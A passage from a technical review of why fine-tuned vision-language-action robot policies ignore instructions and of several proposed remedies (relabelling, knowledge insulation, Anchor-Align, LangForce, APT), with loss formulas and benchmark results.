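After fine-tuning on LIBERO, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 seldom went for a newly requested object, but after fine-tuning on the ambiguous scenes of *InstructMove*, they usually reached the right category of object. The tests differ in other ways, including how much the researchers fine-tuned the models, but the large gap suggests that the fine-tuning data matters more than the choice of model.

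### What one scene can teach

*LangForce* expresses the doubters' point as an inequality. With v for the images, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action,

I(ℓ; a | v) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | a, v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

The left side is the number of bits that instruction and action share once the images are known. H(ℓ | v) is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the scene, which is zero for the 50 red-mug recordings. If the engineer recorded equal numbers of demonstrations for four objects on the same table, H(ℓ | v) would be 2 bits, enough to teach the policy to distinguish four requests.

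In a pilot experiment in the same paper, a VLA did almost as well without instructions as with them. The researchers trained it on a humanoid robot's demonstrations for RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark, and hid the instructions. It succeeded in 44.6% of trials over 24 tasks, compared with 47.8% for the same model with instructions. On the six tasks in which the robot puts something into a cabinet, drawer or microwave and closes it, the model without instructions did slightly better (54.0% against 50.3%).

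The inequality limits what a policy can learn from the demonstrations, but a pretrained backbone also contains knowledge from other data. An engineer can therefore add requests to each scene, or try to preserve and use that knowledge.

### Relabelling old demonstrations

The direct way to add requests is to record more tasks in each scene, and the bridge data on the PIPER arm did something similar. Glossop, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CAST*, add them without new recordings, by generating instructions that the robot could have followed but did not. For manipulation, their method works as follows:

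1. A program splits each recorded run into short segments, such as "pick up the corn" and "move the corn to the pot".
2. At the boundaries between segments, a vision-language model sees the image and the original instruction and proposes another feasible task, such as putting the corn on the plate.
3. A second model turns the new task into a simple command, such as "move the corn to the plate".
4. A policy that already follows such simple commands generates the action, and the program adds the image, the new instruction and the action to the training data.

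Glossop and colleagues applied this method to 60,000 runs from the Bridge dataset and obtained 500,000 new instructions with actions. The same image now appears with several instructions that call for different movements, so the policy can no longer fit the data from the image alone.

They justify the method with a lower bound. With o for the image and c for the simple command,

I(a; ℓ | o) ≥ H(c | o) − H(c | ℓ, o)

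The bound rises when the same image is paired with many commands but each instruction is paired with only one. For example, if a scene has two equally common instructions, each always paired with a different command, the bound is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If each instruction were paired with either command half the time, the bound would be 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

However, the bound rewards any consistent pairing, even an incorrect one, so the labels also need to be accurate. Labels that always paired "red" with a downward movement would score as well as accurate ones, and GR00T-N1.6 learned a rule like this in the coffee-making task. Eleven judges rated 220 of the new instructions and found about 70% correct, but those instructions came from a separate dataset of wheeled-robot navigation. Glossop and colleagues do not give a figure for the manipulation labels.

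Glossop and colleagues tested the method on a real WidowX arm with six tasks, ten trials each, and other objects on the table. The policy trained on the relabelled data succeeded about twice as often as an otherwise identical policy, which often wavered between two plausible actions, such as putting the object in the pot or on the cloth. They also report a 27% gain. If they mean percentage points, the relabelled policy succeeded in a little over half its trials.

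One weakness is that the method generates new actions but no new images, so the policy learns how to start moving towards the plate but never sees the view from halfway there. Glossop and colleagues expect such images to help, but warn that generated ones could be inconsistent with real ones.

### Keeping the backbone intact

Training on more requests helps little if robot training damages the backbone's link between words and objects. *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (Driess, Springenberg and colleagues at Physical Intelligence, 2025) traces much of this damage to the action expert, which starts with random weights. Training normally passes corrections from the expert's output back into the backbone. In the paper's example, π0 was told to put a spoon in the bin but grasped a piece of trash instead.

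Freezing the backbone would avoid the damage, but a frozen backbone has never learned anything about robot control, and policies built on one scored 0% in their tests. Their remedy, knowledge insulation, lets the backbone learn about control by a safer route. The backbone predicts actions as text-like tokens while the expert learns to produce smooth movements from the backbone's features. The loss adds the two parts:

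L = − Σ log p(next token) + α ‖ (ω − a) − f(a_τ) ‖²

Here a is the recorded action chunk, ω is random noise, a_τ is a mixture of the two, and f is the expert's prediction of the difference between noise and action. Training blocks the second term from updating the backbone, which also trains on ordinary captions and questions about images.

Driess and colleagues asked the robot to put named items in a drawer in kitchens absent from the training data. Their model did best, while π0 and a version without the block had trouble following the instruction. But in other tests, the version without the block followed instructions well if it was trained on the captions and questions. Both the block and training on captions and questions therefore seem to protect the backbone, and the experiments do not show that the block is essential.

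Driess and colleagues, who developed the remedy, describe their model's language following as "still far from perfect." They suspect that correlations in the training data still lead it to ignore some instructions, a view close to that of the doubters.

Other researchers' tests were less favourable. In *APT*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) added the block to their own model. In a simulated pick-and-place test, success rose from 56% to 58% with unseen objects but fell from 66% to 40% with unseen containers. *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment* reports that a reimplementation of the method never succeeded when objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO. The reimplementation used a backbone of half a billion parameters and lacked Physical Intelligence's large robot datasets, so this result is weak evidence about π0.5 itself.

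### Anchoring to a frozen copy

The second of these papers proposes a different safeguard, called Anchor-Align, which needs no additional data. During fine-tuning, a frozen copy of the original backbone processes the same images and instructions, and training penalises differences between the two:

L = L_action + λ₁ L_anchor + λ₂ L_align

L_action is the usual imitation loss. L_anchor is the average squared difference between the two networks' internal vectors at every layer. L_align trains the backbone to name the direction of the next movement using one of six words, such as "left" or "down". A program derives the correct word from the recorded action, so if the arm moves on average 4 cm left, 1 cm forward and 1 cm down, the word is "left".

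The researchers tested whether the meaning of these words matters by shuffling them, so that "forward" might stand for a movement to the right. The average score on three LIBERO-PRO tests was 71.9% with the correct words and 61.4% with the shuffled ones, barely above the 61.0% of standard fine-tuning.

In one real-robot test much like the red-mug example, they fine-tuned a policy to put a green mug on a plate, then asked for a pink one in an unfamiliar layout. After standard fine-tuning, the arm picked up the green mug in 18 of 20 trials. With Anchor-Align, it picked up the pink mug in all 20 but placed it on the plate in only eight.

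This is the clearest evidence that better training can remove the failure. The demonstrations for this task had one instruction and one target, so the policy's knowledge of what "pink" means had to come from the backbone. The data left the goal ambiguous, and changing only the training objective changed which goal the policy learned. The policy succeeded in all 20 trials, so its true success rate is probably above 83%.

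The green-mug trials alone do not establish the paper's conclusion that standard fine-tuning had erased the backbone's knowledge of colour. A policy can keep the link between word and object and still go elsewhere, as π0.5 does. A separate test of the backbone is better evidence. In simulation, the backbone lost 94% of its accuracy on questions about images within 10,000 steps of standard fine-tuning, but kept about 65% with Anchor-Align.

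The researchers also sorted the failures on their single-arm robot:

| Failure | Standard fine-tuning | Anchor-Align |
|---|---|---|
| Approached the wrong object | 10 | 1 |
| Chose an object with similar features | 7 | 0 |
| Followed the training trajectory | 15 | 9 |
| Reached the target but did not grasp it | 15 | 8 |
| Grasped it but released it wrongly | 12 | 13 |

Wrong choices of object nearly disappeared, but replayed movements fell by less than half, so a backbone that can interpret "pink" does not necessarily stop the arm from going to a remembered place. The improvement was also limited in simulation, where Anchor-Align raised success from 2.3% to 22.6% when objects swapped places in LIBERO-PRO.

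### Rewarding actions that depend on the words

LangForce is meant to make the policy use the instruction. During training, it compares a version of the policy that receives only images with one that also receives the instruction. Counterfactual Action Guidance, by Fang and colleagues, makes a similar comparison while the robot runs.

Both versions share one network. The researchers add 64 learned tokens, called action queries, whose vectors are the only information that reaches the action module. The backbone processes its input in order, and each token can draw only on earlier ones. If the queries come before the instruction, they can use only the images. If they come after it, they can use both. The full loss is

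L = 0.7 L_words + 0.3 L_images − 0.1 [ log p(ℓ | v, q) − log p(ℓ | v) ]

The first two terms are the imitation losses with and without the words. The images-only loss updates only the action module, so the backbone does not learn the shortcut from it. The bracket compares how well the backbone can guess the instruction when it has the queries, q, and when it has only the images. It is meant to reward actions that reveal which instruction the robot received.

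The formula has two weak points. If a scene has only one instruction, the images already determine it, so in principle the bracket has nothing to reward. The queries in the bracket also come before the instruction, so they cannot contain information about it that the images lack. The bracket may still help the network organise its visual input, but it does not quite measure what the theory describes.

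LangForce still raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5% in SimplerEnv, where the queries alone accounted for 2.3 points of the gain, and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa. On a real Franka arm, the researchers recorded 100 demonstrations each for green, blue and yellow blocks, with several colours on the table, and then asked for a red block that the robot had never handled. LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, its basic version in 2 and π0.5 in 7. LangForce's lead of two successes over π0.5 could easily be chance, and its 21 failures show that a new colour remains difficult.

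Its developers call collecting ambiguous scenes the long-term solution and do not claim that a training objective is enough. They add that shortcuts can still arise with broader data whenever a local correlation between scene and task is easy to exploit.

### Training the action module first

Xu and colleagues also separate images from words, but they do so by training in two stages. In the first, the action expert learns from images and actions alone while the backbone stays frozen. In the second, they double the expert's layers, give it the instruction and train the whole model. A learned gate controls how strongly each layer draws on the backbone.

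It may seem strange to cure a neglect of language by first training without it. Xu and colleagues argue that a randomly initialised expert is drawn to shortcuts because ignoring the words costs it very little. If L_VLA is the lowest possible loss with instructions and L_VA the lowest without them, then

L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε

where ε is small when the images nearly determine the instruction. An expert that already knows how to move can improve further only by using the words. But that improvement is still at most ε, so the argument does not fully explain why the order of training should matter so much.

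One experiment with APT suggests a better reason. Four cans were on a table, and the instruction was to move any can to the bowl. A model trained in one stage chose the red can in 61% of trials and the black can in 36%, while APT chose each of the four at least some of the time. If a policy has kept several possible movements, the instruction can select among them.

Xu and colleagues tested their method and two rivals on LIBERO-PRO. Each figure here averages four suites.

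| Policy | Objects swapped, same instruction | Different object requested | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 21% | 1% | 11% |
| LangForce | 7% | 21% | 14% |
| APT, backbone insulated | 20% | 18% | 19% |
| APT, backbone also trained | 27% | 28% | 27% |

π0.5 coped better when objects moved, and LangForce when the request changed. Xu and colleagues suggest that LangForce leans so heavily on the words that it adapts less well to what it sees. APT did better than both on average, but it still failed in nearly three quarters of trials. On LIBERO-Goal with swapped objects, π0.5 beat both versions of APT, which often chose correctly but hit obstacles.

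On a real arm, APT picked and placed the right object in 90 of 110 trials, compared with 63 for π0.5. The difference was largest when Xu and colleagues joined two practised tasks in a single instruction, such as putting a tea bag in a box and closing the box, then putting a pepper on a plate. APT succeeded in 13 of 20 of these trials and π0.5 in none. All 20 of π0.5's failures were language-related. In 12 the robot misidentified the task, for instance by carrying out the wrong part or switching at the wrong time, and in 8 it failed to find the target named in the instruction.

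In these 20 failures, π0.5 typically put everything in the box, as though the long instruction described one task. All the objects were familiar, and π0.5 did about as well as APT when the experimenters gave the two instructions one after the other, even in new wording. The result shows that π0.5 has trouble dividing up an instruction, which is a different problem from acting on the scene rather than on a single clear request.

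APT and π0.5 also differed in more than the order of training. APT expressed its movements relative to the camera, whereas π0.5 used joint angles, and this may account for some of APT's advantage when objects moved. Xu and colleagues ran both models themselves.

### Requirements, costs and remaining failures

| Remedy | What it needs | Familiar tasks | Failure that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual relabelling | 500,000 generated labels and actions, then retraining | Similar to the ordinary policy when no other objects are present | Probably almost half of trials with other objects present |
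| Knowledge insulation | Image-and-text data, about 20% more computation in training | 94.3% on LIBERO, against 94.2% for π0 | Language following "far from perfect" |
| Anchor-Align | A frozen copy of the backbone during fine-tuning | Above all its rivals on LIBERO | 77% of trials with swapped objects |
| LangForce | Two passes through part of the network in training | 98.4% on LIBERO, against 96.5% for its basic version | 21 of 30 trials with a new colour |
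| APT | Two stages of pretraining on nearly two million recordings | 96.1% on LIBERO, against 96.9% for π0.5 | 73% of altered LIBERO-PRO trials |

None of the remedies makes a robot much worse at familiar tasks. Knowledge insulation may even save time overall, because π0 needed 7.5 times as many training steps to reach a similar level. Anchor-Align is the easiest to adopt for an engineer with one robot and 50 demonstrations, since it changes only the fine-tuning. APT is the most demanding, because without its large pretraining datasets it did much worse with unseen objects, though it still generalised to some extent.

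The last column can't be used to rank the remedies, because each group chose its own tests. Even the two LIBERO-PRO averages cover different tests. The 71.9% for Anchor-Align includes tests with reworded instructions or objects whose appearance has changed, which a policy can pass while ignoring the instructions. Xu and colleagues left those tests out, so their 27% comes from a stricter evaluation.

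The remedies act at different points, so engineers could combine them, but their gains may not be additive. On LIBERO-PRO, APT did worse when the backbone was insulated than when it was also trained. Pathway-Separated Guidance needs no retraining and could be added to any policy that still has some grounding to strengthen.

### The newest robot models

π0.7, which by its developers' account needs no task-specific fine-tuning for some demanding tasks, offers another way around the doubters' objection. If users never fine-tune a robot on one task in one scene, they cannot teach it that particular shortcut. But a robot that makes coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen has not thereby shown that it would do something else there if asked.

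Policies can still pursue the wrong target without fine-tuning. The policies that reached for the Coke can had learned their false cue from pooled pretraining data. The models that often touched the wrong object in Guru and colleagues' benchmark of cluttered simulated scenes had not been fine-tuned on it either.

Independent tests of other recent models suggest that models learn some distinctions much more easily than others from data that makes the instruction necessary. In *InstructMove*, π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 learned to choose by category and colour but not by position, and the policies in Spa-Bench were also weakest on spatial descriptions.

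General multimodal models, such as the GPT model in *Labference*, choose objects well but are still too slow for practised movements. Developers could let such a model choose the object and leave the movement to a VLA, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did with a separate module that locates the target. That would make the choice easier to inspect, but the VLA would still have to go to the chosen object.

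Fine-tuning π0.7 on one task in one scene and then asking it for another object on the same table would directly test the optimists' claim. Jiang and colleagues did this with π0.5 and GR00T N1.7.
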